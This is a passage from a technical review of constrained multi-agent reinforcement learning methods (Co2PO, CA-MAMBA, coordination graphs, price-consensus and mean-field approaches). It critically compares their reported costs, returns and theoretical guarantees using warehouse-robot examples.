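2. If this probability exceeds a threshold τ, the agent writes a message to the board. The message contains a summary of its state, its intended movement, a signal about yielding and the predicted probability.
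3. The agent compares its own situation with the messages on the board and reads the three that are most similar.
4. Its actor chooses an action from its observation and what it has read.

The predictor learns from recorded costs. A step counts as hazardous if the cost exceeds 0.1 at that step or within the next H steps, where H is a chosen *lookahead*. If the costs over five steps are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the first step counts as hazardous with H = 3 but not with H = 0. Patel and Truong acknowledge that this labelling needs a cost signal at every step and a cut-off chosen by hand.

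The threshold starts at 0.10 and adapts during training so that agents write in about 5 per cent of steps. If they write more often, the threshold rises, up to a maximum of 0.95. In a crowded warehouse where far more than 5 per cent of steps are risky, this would suppress some useful warnings.

Leaving out the terms that train the critics, the loss has three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{priced}}+0.5\,L_{\text{hazard}}+0.001\,L_{\text{write}}$$

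L_priced is PPO's clipped loss with a Lagrange multiplier on cost, much as in MAPPO-Lagrangian. L_hazard measures the predictor's errors, and L_write is a small penalty for writing. Co2PO therefore keeps the usual Lagrange multiplier on cost and adds communication.

At the blind junction, the predicted risk for a robot about to cross may be high enough to trigger a message, and its colleague can then wait. The rule works less well when a robot has information that matters mainly to another. A robot in a clear aisle may notice a fallen pallet round the corner from robot 2. If its own predicted risk is low, it writes nothing, although robot 2 needs the information. Every agent also needs access to the board. Patel and Truong describe larger teams as an open problem, because agents searching the board may then need compressed messages or a way to choose whose messages to read.

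### Higher returns, with violations along the way

Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on velocity tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, using three seeds and three million simulation steps per run.

| Task | Feasible return, Co2PO | Feasible return, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Final cost, Co2PO | Final cost, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Peak cost, Co2PO | Peak cost, MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 2,054 | 1,904 | 15.17 | 1.10 | 133 | 3 |
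| Ant, 2 agents | 1,418 | 1,315 | 13.82 | 1.39 | 133 | 3 |
| Ant, 4 agents | 1,468 | 1,374 | 11.34 | 1.47 | 126 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah, 6 agents | 1,894 | 1,778 | 8.85 | 2.19 | 154 | 4 |
| Average | 1,709 | 1,593 | 12.30 | 1.54 | 137 | 3.5 |

Co2PO's feasible return, the best return at a checkpoint within budget, is about 7 per cent higher on average than MAPPO-Lagrangian's. Co2PO also had the higher average return at the end of training, 1,621 against 1,482, so the gain does not depend on selecting the best checkpoint. Both methods ended within budget on all four tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian incurred only 6 per cent of the permitted cost, whereas Co2PO incurred about half, partly by moving faster.

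The difference in training is much larger. The headline comparison gives peak costs of 231 for Co2PO and 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, while the task-by-task results average 137 and 3.5. By either measure, Co2PO's peak cost was at least five times the budget. Co2PO took 1.6 to 2.8 million of the three million steps to become feasible, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was feasible at 16,000. Patel and Truong state that Co2PO aims for safe policies at deployment, not safe training. That is acceptable in a simulator, but it rules out learning on a real warehouse floor.

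They also call its final costs predictable, citing a variation of 20 per cent, but that figure measures how much the average costs differ between the four tasks. Someone training a new team needs to know how much costs vary between runs on the same task, where the standard deviation is between 35 and 63 per cent of the mean.

Settings other than communication may have contributed to the gain. MAPPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 0.78, compared with 0.1 for Co2PO, and changed it in steps one fiftieth as large. Its actors also had a learning rate less than a fifth of Co2PO's. A large multiplier that falls slowly would make a team cautious whether or not its members communicate.

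### What the ablations isolate

The ablations give a fairer test of the messages because they keep Co2PO's settings. The table shows feasible returns, with MAPPO-Lagrangian added for comparison.

| Version | HalfCheetah, 2 agents | Ant, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full Co2PO | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No shared board | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Writing at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No hazard loss | 1,936 | 566 |
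| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,904 | 1,374 |

Without the board, Co2PO performed almost exactly like MAPPO-Lagrangian on both tasks. This is good evidence that the messages, and not just the different settings, produced the gain, though each version was run with only three seeds. Writing to the board at every step was no better than having no board on HalfCheetah and worse on Ant, so when agents write seems to matter too.

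Removing the hazard loss had a much larger effect on Ant, where the final cost also rose from 11.3 to 28.2, over the budget. Badly timed messages alone are unlikely to explain the larger effect, because the team that wrote constantly lost only 13 per cent of its return. An untrained predictor also puts a meaningless probability into every message, which may mislead the agents that read it.

Lookahead reduced the average final cost on the velocity tasks, but more steps did not always reduce it further. The cost was 19.34 with no lookahead, 12.30 with three steps, 16.32 with five and 9.42 with eight. The listed settings for Co2PO give a lookahead of eight, but the main results match those for three steps almost exactly, so they may understate what the method can do.

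These velocity tasks are an odd test of messages about intentions, because the agents are parts of one body with a speed limit, not separate robots that might collide. Patel and Truong argue that the benefits grow with the need for coordination and are largest on Ant, but the relative benefits are about the same on both bodies, between 6 and 8 per cent.

### The MultiGoal results

The MultiGoal tasks do use separate robots, which are ant-shaped and walk to goals. Patel and Truong report a gain of about 40 per cent over MAPPO-Lagrangian on these tasks. They also write that no method met the budget, but the two statements refer to different levels of difficulty.

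The 40 per cent comes from the easiest level, where Co2PO's feasible return was 10 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's was about 7. Every method had zero cost on that level, including those that ignore cost, so it does not test whether a team can stay within a cost budget. HAPPO, which neither limits cost nor sends messages, had the highest return, at 13.

On the two harder levels, every method ended far over the cost budget of 25. On the middle level, Co2PO earned a reward of 2.59 at a cost of 78.77, while HAPPO earned 8.84 at a cost of 47.38. On the hardest level, Co2PO earned 1.11 at a cost of 71.27, and MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 1.17 at a cost of 76.27. Patel and Truong suggest that training needs signals that better reflect delayed effects, such as when a robot yields early and prevents a conflict much later.

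## CA-MAMBA: learning the constraint in a learned simulator

A team that learns a limit by trial must first exceed it, incurring the cost the limit is meant to prevent, as Co2PO's teams did on the velocity tasks. The methods described so far also need new episodes from the real system for every policy update.

CA-MAMBA, which Shmueli and Shperberg presented in October 2026, moves most of the learning into a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recorded episodes to predict what happens next. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) explains that the Dreamer family of algorithms trains policies entirely on episodes that such a network generates. Collisions in those episodes don't damage real robots. The robots must still supply the recordings, so the method reduces the number of real episodes but can't eliminate them.

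### Adding cost to a team's world model

The first methods to learn a constraint in a learned simulator were for single agents. The LAMBDA algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) trains cost critics on imagined episodes. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added a cost predictor to a later version of Dreamer and reached almost zero cost on five navigation tasks in which the robot's only sensor was a camera.

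For teams, Egorov and Shpilman (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own copy of a world model and let the copies exchange short messages. In StarCraft battles, their method, MAMBA, needed about a tenth as many steps as methods without a model. *Models as Agents* (2023) credits MAMBA with that saving but calls its overall improvement relatively limited, possibly because team dynamics are so complex. MAMBA predicts reward but not cost, so CA-MAMBA (Cost-Aware MAMBA) combines it with SafeDreamer's cost prediction.

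Each robot's model summarises what the robot has seen as a memory and a random draw. The random draw represents what the memory can't determine, such as whether a blind aisle is occupied. When the program trains on recordings, it computes the draw's distribution twice, with and without the current camera image, and pushes the second distribution towards the first. Imagined episodes have no images, so the model uses the distribution computed without one.

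Small networks take the summary as input and predict the shared reward and the robot's own cost. Without the cost predictor, nothing in training would make the summary retain signs of danger, so a cost critic that uses the summary might have little to learn from. The predicted team cost is the mean of the agents' cost predictions.

At each step, the robots exchange their previous actions and the random parts of their summaries, which are 160 bits each. Each robot therefore learns what its teammates did, whereas DeCOM's agents share what they provisionally intend to do.

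Training repeats the following round:

1. The team finishes a real episode. The program stores it and records its total cost.
2. The world model trains on recorded sequences.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the current actors play 14 steps inside the model, which supplies the rewards and costs.
4. Central critics, which read all the agents' summaries, estimate the reward and cost still to come after those steps.
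5. The actors update with PPO's clipped objective on A_R − λA_C.
6. The price λ moves in proportion to the real episode's cost minus the budget.

Steps 3 to 6 run four times, with new imagined episodes each time, before the next real episode. The program standardises the two advantages separately, so at λ = 1, which Shmueli and Shperberg call *parity*, a typical difference in cost weighs as much as a typical difference in reward. (Their symbol for the price is β.)

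### Why the price follows real cost

The version of SafeDreamer that trains its policy in imagination also sets its Lagrange multiplier from imagined cost, which is risky if the model underestimates cost. Suppose the budget is two collisions per shift and the model predicts a third fewer collisions than really happen. The multiplier would stop rising once the model predicted two collisions, when the real fleet was having three, whereas a multiplier based on real episodes would keep rising.

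With α for the step size and C_k for the cost of the k-th real episode, Shmueli and Shperberg prove that after K rounds

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(C_k-d)\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{4\alpha K}$$

If λ levels off, the right side shrinks to zero and the long-run average cost meets the budget. As with other primal-dual methods, this doesn't limit the number of violations, because low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. This argument also doesn't prove that λ will level off.

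Even a correct multiplier λ can't help if the model predicts no cost for an unsafe action. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions and a budget of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. If the model predicts no cost for either, the actor prefers the unsafe action whatever the value of λ. Costs in real episodes keep raising λ, but this has no effect because λ multiplies a predicted cost difference of zero.

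### The gap between imagined and real cost

Suppose the same policy runs for H steps from the same starting situations, once on the real system and once in the model. With J_C for the real discounted cost and Ĵ_C for the imagined one,

$$J_C-\hat J_C=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[B_c(t)+\gamma B_V(t)\big]$$

B_c(t) is the real cost at step t minus the predicted cost, averaged over the situations that the real team reaches. B_V(t) accounts for errors in predicting the next situation. It is the model's predicted cost up to step H from the real next situations, minus its predicted cost from the next situations it generates. A wrong prediction that does not affect future cost therefore adds nothing, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

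Suppose a model predicts 0.10 collisions for the first step when the true average is 0.12. It also predicts a 20 per cent chance that the next junction is occupied when the true chance is 30 per cent, and in its predictions an occupied junction adds one later collision. Then B_c is 0.02 and B_V is 0.1, so at γ = 0.99 this step adds 0.119 to the gap.

In principle, engineers could use the formula to set a safety margin, keeping the imagined cost below the budget by at least the largest possible gap between imagined and real cost. If costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, the gap over 14 steps is at most 13.1ε_c + 83.2ε_P, where ε_c bounds the bias in predicted cost and ε_P bounds the average error in the probabilities of the next situation. The margin is useless once ε_P is above 0.16, because the bound then exceeds 13.1, the largest gap that costs in this range allow.

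For a team, ε_P is at most the sum of the agents' separate errors plus a term for correlations between agents. The model draws each agent's next state independently, so it can't represent these correlations. Suppose a power dip stops two robots together in half of all steps, and neither ever stops alone. A model with the correct stopping probability for each robot still gives a probability of 0.5 that exactly one stops, and this alone makes ε_P 0.5.

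Training logs give a useful estimate of the cost bias but not of the transition error. On the speed-limit tasks, the cost bias was at most 0.004 per step, or about 0.05 over 14 steps, which is a sixth of the budget for those steps. On the two-agent HalfCheetah, the logs give an upper limit of 0.73 per agent for the transition error, far above 0.16. The true error may be much smaller, because this estimate compares predictions made with and without the next observation, and those differ even in a perfect model.

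Shmueli and Shperberg also compared the model's predicted cost with the real cost in 18 runs on one StarCraft battle and one robot. The model underestimated the real cost in 17 of them. With the learned Lagrange multiplier, it underestimated cost by 33 per cent in the battle and 35 per cent on the robot at a limit of 25, though the three robot runs varied from 4 to 68 per cent.

The estimated error terms don't account for these gaps. On the robot they add up to about 0.002, a tenth of the measured gap. In the battle they would imply a gap of about 0.83, more than twice the measured 0.35, partly because the estimate of B_V counts future cost beyond the 14 steps.

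### StarCraft battles with a price on casualties

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit, sees only its surroundings and fights an enemy that the game controls. Shmueli and Shperberg added a cost of 1 for every unit the team loses. If enemies remain at the end, surviving units normally count as lost too, so a team can't keep its cost low by hiding. They tested 12 battles, each under two cost limits, zero and either 1 or 4, and ran nearly all of the 24 configurations three times.

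After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower average cost than both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of the 24 configurations and a higher win rate in 22. But by then each of the other two methods had not won a single battle in 22 configurations, and a team that never wins incurs the full cost. The comparison therefore mostly shows which team learned to fight first. Shmueli and Shperberg agree that faster learning explains much of the difference in cost.

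The table follows MAPPO-Lagrangian further in five configurations. At 100,000 steps it had lost every unit and won nothing in all five.

| Battle | Limit | CA-MAMBA, 100,000 steps: cost / win rate | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million: cost / win rate | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 5 million: cost / win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines against 3 | 1 | 0.60 / 0.96 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 |
| 8 Marines against 8 | 0 | 2.05 / 0.95 | 5.67 / 0.61 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
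| 8 Marines against 8 | 4 | 5.03 / 0.69 | 5.96 / 0.53 | 1.10 / 0.99 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 1 | 2.67 / 0.17 | 3.02 / 0.00 | 3.00 / 0.00 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 4 | 7.54 / 0.11 | 8.08 / 0.00 | 8.00 / 0.00 |

In the median configuration, MAPPO-Lagrangian needed between 10 and 20 times as many steps to match CA-MAMBA in both cost and win rate. With 50 times as many steps, it did better than CA-MAMBA on both measures in 18 configurations, but in five it never matched CA-MAMBA.

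MACPO still trailed in most configurations after five million steps, though its settings may be partly responsible. They include a discount factor of 0.2 for safety. If the program applies this factor to costs, a cost three steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one.

At 100,000 steps, no method met a limit of zero casualties in any battle, though MAPPO-Lagrangian later did so in one, with two Marines against a single Zealot. CA-MAMBA met five of the 12 nonzero limits at 100,000 steps, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met five after a million steps and eight after five million. Four of CA-MAMBA's five successes had a limit of one casualty. In those battles, its teams also averaged less than one casualty when the limit was zero, so these four successes are weak evidence that it can follow a particular limit.

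Reward and casualties hardly conflict in these battles, since a team that keeps its units alive is more likely to win. With eight Marines, the stricter limit led to fewer casualties and more wins. A second StarCraft cost, which counts pairs of moving units that come too close, resembles the warehouse more. In 9 of 10 battles, CA-MAMBA won more often after 100,000 steps than MACPO did after a million, but its collision cost was lower in only 4.

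### Robots with speed limits

On the velocity tasks, going faster earns more reward but eventually breaks the limit. The table shows reward and average cost, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

| Robot | CA-MAMBA, 1 million steps | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 1 million | MACPO, 1 million | MAPPO-Lagrangian, 10 million | MACPO, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2 agents | 1,836 / 17.4 | 439 / 0.1 | 268 / 0.2 | 1,580 / 1.4 | 798 / 10.5 |
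| Ant, 4 agents | 1,574 / 0.5 | 562 / 0.3 | 374 / 0.3 | 1,866 / 0.1 | 1,287 / 23.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 agents | 2,527 / 16.6 | 791 / 0.2 | 207 / 0.0 | 1,141 / 0.0 | 1,374 / 22.0 |

With equal numbers of steps, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times the reward of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three ended within the cost limit. The low costs of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian at that stage are weak evidence that they had learned to respect the limit, because their robots had barely learned to move. Even with ten times as many steps, the other methods overtook CA-MAMBA in only one case, MAPPO-Lagrangian on the four-agent Ant.

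On the two-agent Ant, CA-MAMBA incurred less total cost in training than MACPO but more per step. Its total was about 23,000 over one million steps, compared with about 93,000 for MACPO over ten million, and it reached a better policy. Huang and colleagues instead measure training cost as an average per step, which was about 0.023 for CA-MAMBA, two and a half times MACPO's. CA-MAMBA's average cost reached 83 at 800,000 steps. Over the first million steps, its episodes exceeded the limit by a combined 14,500, and MACPO's by almost nothing.

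With much tighter limits of 0.2, 1 and 5, CA-MAMBA ended over the limit on all three robots, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three limits after ten million steps.

### Changing the price

Either the learned model or the multiplier λ could cause the agents to miss a limit. To separate the two causes, Shmueli and Shperberg kept the model and changed the rule for setting λ. The table covers the eight-Marine battle at a limit of zero and the two-agent HalfCheetah at two limits. The row for λ fixed at 1 averages two sets of three HalfCheetah runs.

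| Price | Marines: cost / win rate | HalfCheetah, limit 5: cost / reward | HalfCheetah, limit 25: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from real cost | 2.05 / 0.95 | 18.2 / 1,974 | 16.6 / 2,527 |
| Learned from imagined cost | 2.49 / 0.95 | 29.1 / 1,971 | 87.0 / 1,913 |
| PID rule on real cost | 8.00 / 0.00 | 6.1 / 2,077 | 25.3 / 1,555 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 / 0.97 | 1.5 / 1,970 | 2.0 / 2,094 |
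| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 / 0.00 | – | – |
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 / 0.63 | 473.7 / 2,683 | 399.5 / 2,550 |

Setting the multiplier λ to 1 instead of zero reduced casualties by two thirds, and the team won more often, so the model's cost predictions are informative despite their bias. The learned λ rose slowly because it increases by only 0.00004 per episode for each casualty over the limit, and 100,000 steps cover only about 3,000 battles. Even if the team lost all eight Marines in every battle, λ would reach only 0.96, and it actually ended at 0.54.

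Setting λ too high gave worse results than setting it to zero. The PID rule, with settings chosen for the robots, pushed λ above 8 within 600 steps, before the team had learned to fight. The Marines then avoided combat until time ran out in nearly every battle, so they won nothing and incurred the full cost of 8. Fixing λ at 5 had the same result. In those runs, the cost critic predicted only 0.13 future casualties on average, so its predictions seem to have largely left out the cost of running out of time.

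On HalfCheetah, fixing λ at 1 kept all six runs within the cost limit of 5 without reducing reward. This is not clear support for fixed penalties, because the program standardises the advantages separately, so the effective penalty still rises as violations become rarer. A fixed λ also does not adapt to the limit. At a limit of 25, the robots incurred less than a tenth of the allowed cost and earned 10 to 25 per cent less reward than with a learned λ. Starting λ at 1 and then letting it adjust is a promising compromise. At a limit of 5, this gave an average cost of 4.0 and a reward of 2,266, though one of the three runs ended over the limit.

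The results favour updating the Lagrange multiplier from real cost rather than imagined cost, most clearly on HalfCheetah at a cost limit of 25. However, they don't isolate the effect of the model underestimating cost, because an imagined return starts partway through an episode and discounts later costs, so it can be lower than the episode's total cost even if the model is perfect.

### Acting without messages

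In another robot test, the agents ignored their teammates' messages in every real episode, although the messages were still used to train the model and generate imagined episodes. At a cost limit of 25, the four-agent Ant did as well without messages as with them, with a reward of 1,657 against 1,574. The two-agent Ant's reward fell from 1,836 to 1,491, which is within the variation between runs. HalfCheetah's reward fell from 2,527 to 982 and its average cost rose to 64.4, over the limit, but both figures varied enormously across the three runs.

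This comes closer to cutting the link than the ablations of DeCOM and Co2PO do, though here the link was down from the start of training. HalfCheetah's loss could come from the missing information or from the mismatch between how its agents trained and how they acted. Training a team without messages throughout would help separate these explanations.

### Computing time and larger teams

CA-MAMBA needs fewer real steps but more computing for each one. In the eight-Marine battle, it took about 16 hours for 100,000 steps. MAPPO-Lagrangian took about 33 hours for five million and ended with fewer than half as many casualties as CA-MAMBA. A learned simulator may not be worthwhile where a fast one already exists, but the case for it is stronger when real steps are slow or dangerous.

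The advantage may also shrink as teams grow. Egorov and Shpilman tested MAMBA, without costs, on a simulated railway against the winning reinforcement-learning entry of a 2020 competition. MAMBA learned much faster with five trains. With 15, it learned more slowly than the winning entry, although the two performed comparably after 1.5 million steps. Egorov and Shpilman suggest that denser traffic needs a more expressive world model and more data to train it.

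## Coordination graphs: replacing the central critic in large teams

Ten robots with five moves each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. If a critic had one output per joint action, most of those actions would rarely appear in its training data. Even if the state never changed, a training run of three million steps could cover less than a third of them.

The central critics in MADDPG and DeCOM take the joint action as an input instead. With one input for each move of each robot, ten robots need only 50 inputs, but the network still has to predict the cost of millions of combinations it has never seen. MAPPO's critic doesn't take actions as input, so the number of joint actions does not affect it directly. Its difficulty is the number of possible states, since ten robots on a floor of 100 squares can be arranged in about 10²⁰ ways.

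### Splitting reward and cost over pairs

In a large warehouse, most robots have no effect on each other at any given moment. A *coordination graph* uses this by linking only those agents whose actions jointly affect the reward or cost. In CG-CMARL, the method that Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose, both signals are sums over pairs of agents:

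$$r(s,a)=\sum_{(i,k)}r_{ik}(s_i,s_k,a_i,a_k),\qquad c(s,a)=\sum_{(i,k)}c_{ik}(s_i,s_k,a_i,a_k)$$

Ten robots form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 joint moves, so the program compares 1,125 values per step instead of 9.8 million. All pairs share one network, which is trained on their pooled data.

For each pair, the network estimates the future reward Q^R and the future cost Q^C of every joint move. The team then chooses the joint action with the highest total:

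$$\max_a\sum_{(i,k)}\big[Q^R_{ik}(a_i,a_k)-\lambda\,Q^C_{ik}(a_i,a_k)\big]$$

There are no separate actors, because these values determine the actions directly.

### A chain of three robots

Suppose robots 1 and 2 share one junction, and robots 2 and 3 share another. In a single step, robot 1 delivers two parcels if it goes, robot 2 delivers three and robot 3 delivers two. Two robots that enter the same junction collide once. The table shows the pair values at λ = 3, with robot 2's parcels counted in the first pair.

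| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Robot 1 waits | 3 | 0 |
| Robot 3 goes | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Robot 3 waits | 0 | 0 |

The first pair does best if robot 2 goes, but the second does best if it waits. Each pair sends robot 2 the best value it can reach for each of robot 2's moves. The first pair sends 3 for going and 2 for waiting, and the second sends 0 and 2. Going totals 3 and waiting totals 4, so robot 2 waits and the other two go. At λ = 1 the totals are 5 and 4, so all three go and there are two collisions.

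This procedure, called *Max-Sum*, finds the best joint action on any graph without loops, such as a chain. CG-CMARL links every pair of agents, which creates loops once there are three or more, and Max-Sum may then miss the best joint action or fail to converge. The program runs ten rounds of messages and blends each new message with the previous one to keep the messages stable.

### A price chosen after training

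The multiplier λ does not affect what the network learns, so an operator can train once and then try many values of λ. MAPPO-Lagrangian would need a new training run for each value.

A fixed λ can't reach every budget, just like the fixed penalty in the single-controller warehouse. With a budget of one collision in the chain, robots 1 and 2 could go for five parcels, but at λ = 1.5 the team switches directly from sending all three robots to sending only the outer two.

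A second limitation is that the network Q^C learns to predict future cost for a team that maximises reward and ignores cost from the next step on. For example, an aisle may lead to a junction where waiting one step would prevent a crash. A team that ignores cost would not wait, so Q^C predicts a crash if a robot enters the aisle, and a high λ keeps robots out of it. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues regard this error as conservative, but it can also make the team less safe, because a robot may avoid that aisle by taking a route with a real collision risk of one half. They acknowledge that their convergence guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy the team carries out.

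### What the theorems require

The main structural assumption is that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. With this assumption and enough exploration, each pair's estimates converge. But these estimates treat both agents' future moves as free choices, and when two pairs share an agent, the best move for that agent may differ between them. In the chain at λ = 3, the best values of the two pairs add up to 5, while the best joint action is worth 4.

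The paper's bound on the resulting loss multiplies errors of this kind by 2/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 that factor is 20,000, so the bound allows an error of 0.001 per step to cause a loss of up to 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that is a fifth of the largest possible return.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also claim that the Lagrange multiplier converges to its best value and that the resulting policy solves the constrained problem. Both claims rely on the zero-gap theorem for single agents, although their agents have separate policies. The lifting game, in which the two robots form the only pair, meets their assumptions but has a duality gap.

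### Better coverage, but no test of a budget

The experiments use Simple Spread, in which agents on a flat plane try to cover an equal number of landmarks. The cost counts pairs of agents that come too close, so it is exactly a sum over pairs. The reward does not split this way because coverage depends on whichever agent is nearest to each landmark. CG-CMARL assigns each pair the sum of what its two agents individually add to coverage. With three or more agents, these amounts do not add up to the team's reward.

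The table shows overlapping pairs per 1,000 steps and the percentage of landmarks covered at the end, averaged over two training seeds. DCG is an earlier coordination-graph method without constraints. DCG and MAPPO use the strongest collision penalty tested, and MAPPO-Lagrangian uses the cost limit that gave fewer overlaps.

| Agents | CG-CMARL, λ = 0 | CG-CMARL, λ = 1 | CG-CMARL, λ = 2 | DCG | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
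|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 / 47.6 | 3.4 / 17.5 | 3.0 / 8.3 | 32.2 / 24.2 | 8.4 / 10.9 | 6.7 / 10.0 |
| 4 | 24.3 / 37.5 | 10.3 / 26.8 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 75.6 / 23.6 | 17.2 / 9.9 | 12.2 / 8.0 |
| 6 | 41.3 / 33.3 | 28.9 / 28.7 | 17.2 / 22.4 | 154.4 / 24.2 | 18.3 / 7.2 | 18.8 / 4.5 |
| 10 | 122.3 / 27.1 | 53.4 / 21.8 | 34.3 / 12.2 | 214.5 / 19.3 | 38.7 / 17.4 | 24.7 / 12.6 |

With three or four agents, CG-CMARL can match or beat every baseline on both measures at once, given the right λ. The paper claims this for all team sizes, but its results don't support the claim for ten agents, where MAPPO-Lagrangian had fewer overlaps and slightly more coverage than CG-CMARL at λ = 2. This comparison is unreliable, since the standard deviation implies that MAPPO-Lagrangian's two runs covered about 4 and 21 per cent of the landmarks. The text also reports coverage of 70 to 82 per cent for three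 agents, but the highest value in the full results is 47.6 per cent.

CG-CMARL keeps much of its advantage over DCG even without the constraint. At λ = 0, where CG-CMARL ignores cost, its three agents covered about twice as many landmarks as DCG's and had a sixth as many overlaps. Different reward signals for each pair of agents may explain this, but the paper doesn't isolate their effect.

The experiments also do not show that a team can stay within a set limit. The limit in training was zero collisions, which no version achieved. With a limit of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall during training. The proof also requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit, which is impossible when the limit is zero.

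Amaya-Corredor and colleagues point out that the collision rate per pair at λ = 1 was about the same for ten agents as for three. But they also made the agents smaller in larger teams, so the area in which two agents overlap is only 40 per cent as large with ten agents as with three.

### A load carried by everyone

Some costs can't be split over pairs. Suppose three robots carry a load that hits a shelf, at a cost of 1, only if all three push left. Each robot pushes left half the time, and each pair receives a third of the cost. When robots 1 and 2 push left, robot 3 does so half the time, so their pair learns an expected cost of 1/6. The three pairs then predict a total cost of 0.5 when all the robots push left, instead of 1, and 1/6 when only two do, instead of 0. Better pair values would reduce these errors, but the prediction for at least one combination of actions would still be wrong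 by 1/8 or more.

A group of three robots fixes the prediction but has 125 joint actions, compared with 25 for a pair. If ten robots carry the load, the group is the whole team, and there are again 9.8 million joint actions. Larger groups also don't solve the second problem, which is that the load moves according to everyone's pushes, so the robots' next states are no longer independent. SafeDiSTL can handle such a load because it divides the cost by differentiating through a simulator.

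### Agreeing on a price

If every agent's reward and cost depend only on its own state and action, the agents can train separately. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies buildings that share a limit on electricity from the grid. Each building's policy takes the price λ as an extra input, which is called *state augmentation*. The policy trains on randomly chosen prices, so the same policy can respond to any price.

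In use, each of the N buildings keeps its own copy of the price. After every step, it compares its consumption Cᵢ with an equal share of the limit d, then moves its price towards the average of its neighbours' prices:

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\alpha(C_i-d/N)\big),\qquad \lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i-\epsilon\big(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda_{\text{neighbours}}\big)$$

Suppose three buildings use 4, 1 and 1 kilowatts under a shared limit of 6. The team is within its limit, but the first building is 2 kilowatts over an equal share. Without the second update, its price would keep rising. If all three are neighbours, the averaging lets the others' unused shares cancel its excess.

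This structure also removes the duality gap, because the totals are sums of the agents' separate contributions and the agents do as well by randomising independently as by randomising jointly.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the agents' Lagrange multipliers stay close together, and closer if the network is well connected or the agents average more often. They also bound how far the team can exceed the limit, assuming that the average multiplier approaches the optimal one. That assumption can fail when some agents have more neighbours than others, because the averaging gives those agents more weight. In a hypothetical star network, a hub building uses 1 kilowatt and four outer buildings use 3 each, under a total limit of 10. The hub has four neighbours and each outer building has one, so the hub counts as much as the other four together. The weighted average is therefore 2 kilowatts,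 which is an equal share of the limit, so the multipliers can settle while the team uses 13.

In the main experiment, seven buildings had to keep average grid use below 27 per cent of peak demand. With the price exchange, they stayed below this limit in all ten runs, and their energy cost was within 0.1 per cent of the cost for a team with one centrally updated price. Without the exchange, they also stayed below the limit, but only by postponing more and more of their demand. The prices of the two buildings with double demand rose to the cap of 15.

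The method also ran with 1,000 agents after 27 minutes of training, because all of them shared two policies. That test measured running time and agreement on the price, so it provides little evidence about compliance with the constraints at that size. According to the paper, central critics limit other methods to a few dozen agents. The constrained methods it lists for interacting agents handle at most 20, but the list omits DeCOM, which was used with 500 vehicles.

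Warehouse collisions don't fit this model because they depend on two robots at once. A shared limit on battery charging would fit, as long as the robots don't interfere with each other.

### Price estimates for agents that interact

Two distributed primal-dual methods handle problems in which agents affect one another. In *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, the constraint limits the average of the agents' costs, and each cost may depend on everyone's actions. Every agent keeps its own critic and estimate of the Lagrange multiplier. The paper proves that the estimates converge to a common value and that learning reaches an equilibrium, which need not be the best policy. The method needs no central computer, but the input is still large because each agent must observe the full state and the joint action.

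*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the input by ignoring distant agents. Each agent has its own constraint and Lagrange multiplier, so the method does not enforce a single team budget. An agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' states, and its policy uses the states and policy parameters of agents up to κₚ links away. The algorithm, DSPD, approaches a stationary point with an error of order γ^((κ+1)/κₚ), where κ sets how far away rewards still count.

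That error can shrink very slowly as κ grows. With κₚ = 1 and κ = 3, the factor is 0.24 at γ = 0.7 but 0.96 at γ = 0.99. Reducing it to 0.1 at γ = 0.99 would require a κ of about 229 links, which would include every agent in most networks.

### Many similar agents

*Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)* treats agents as interchangeable. Each agent's reward, cost and next state may depend on its own state and action, and on the shares of the population in each state and taking each action. The planner solves the problem for an infinite population with a slightly tighter budget. For a large enough team, the paper proves that the resulting policy meets the original budget, with a loss of reward of order

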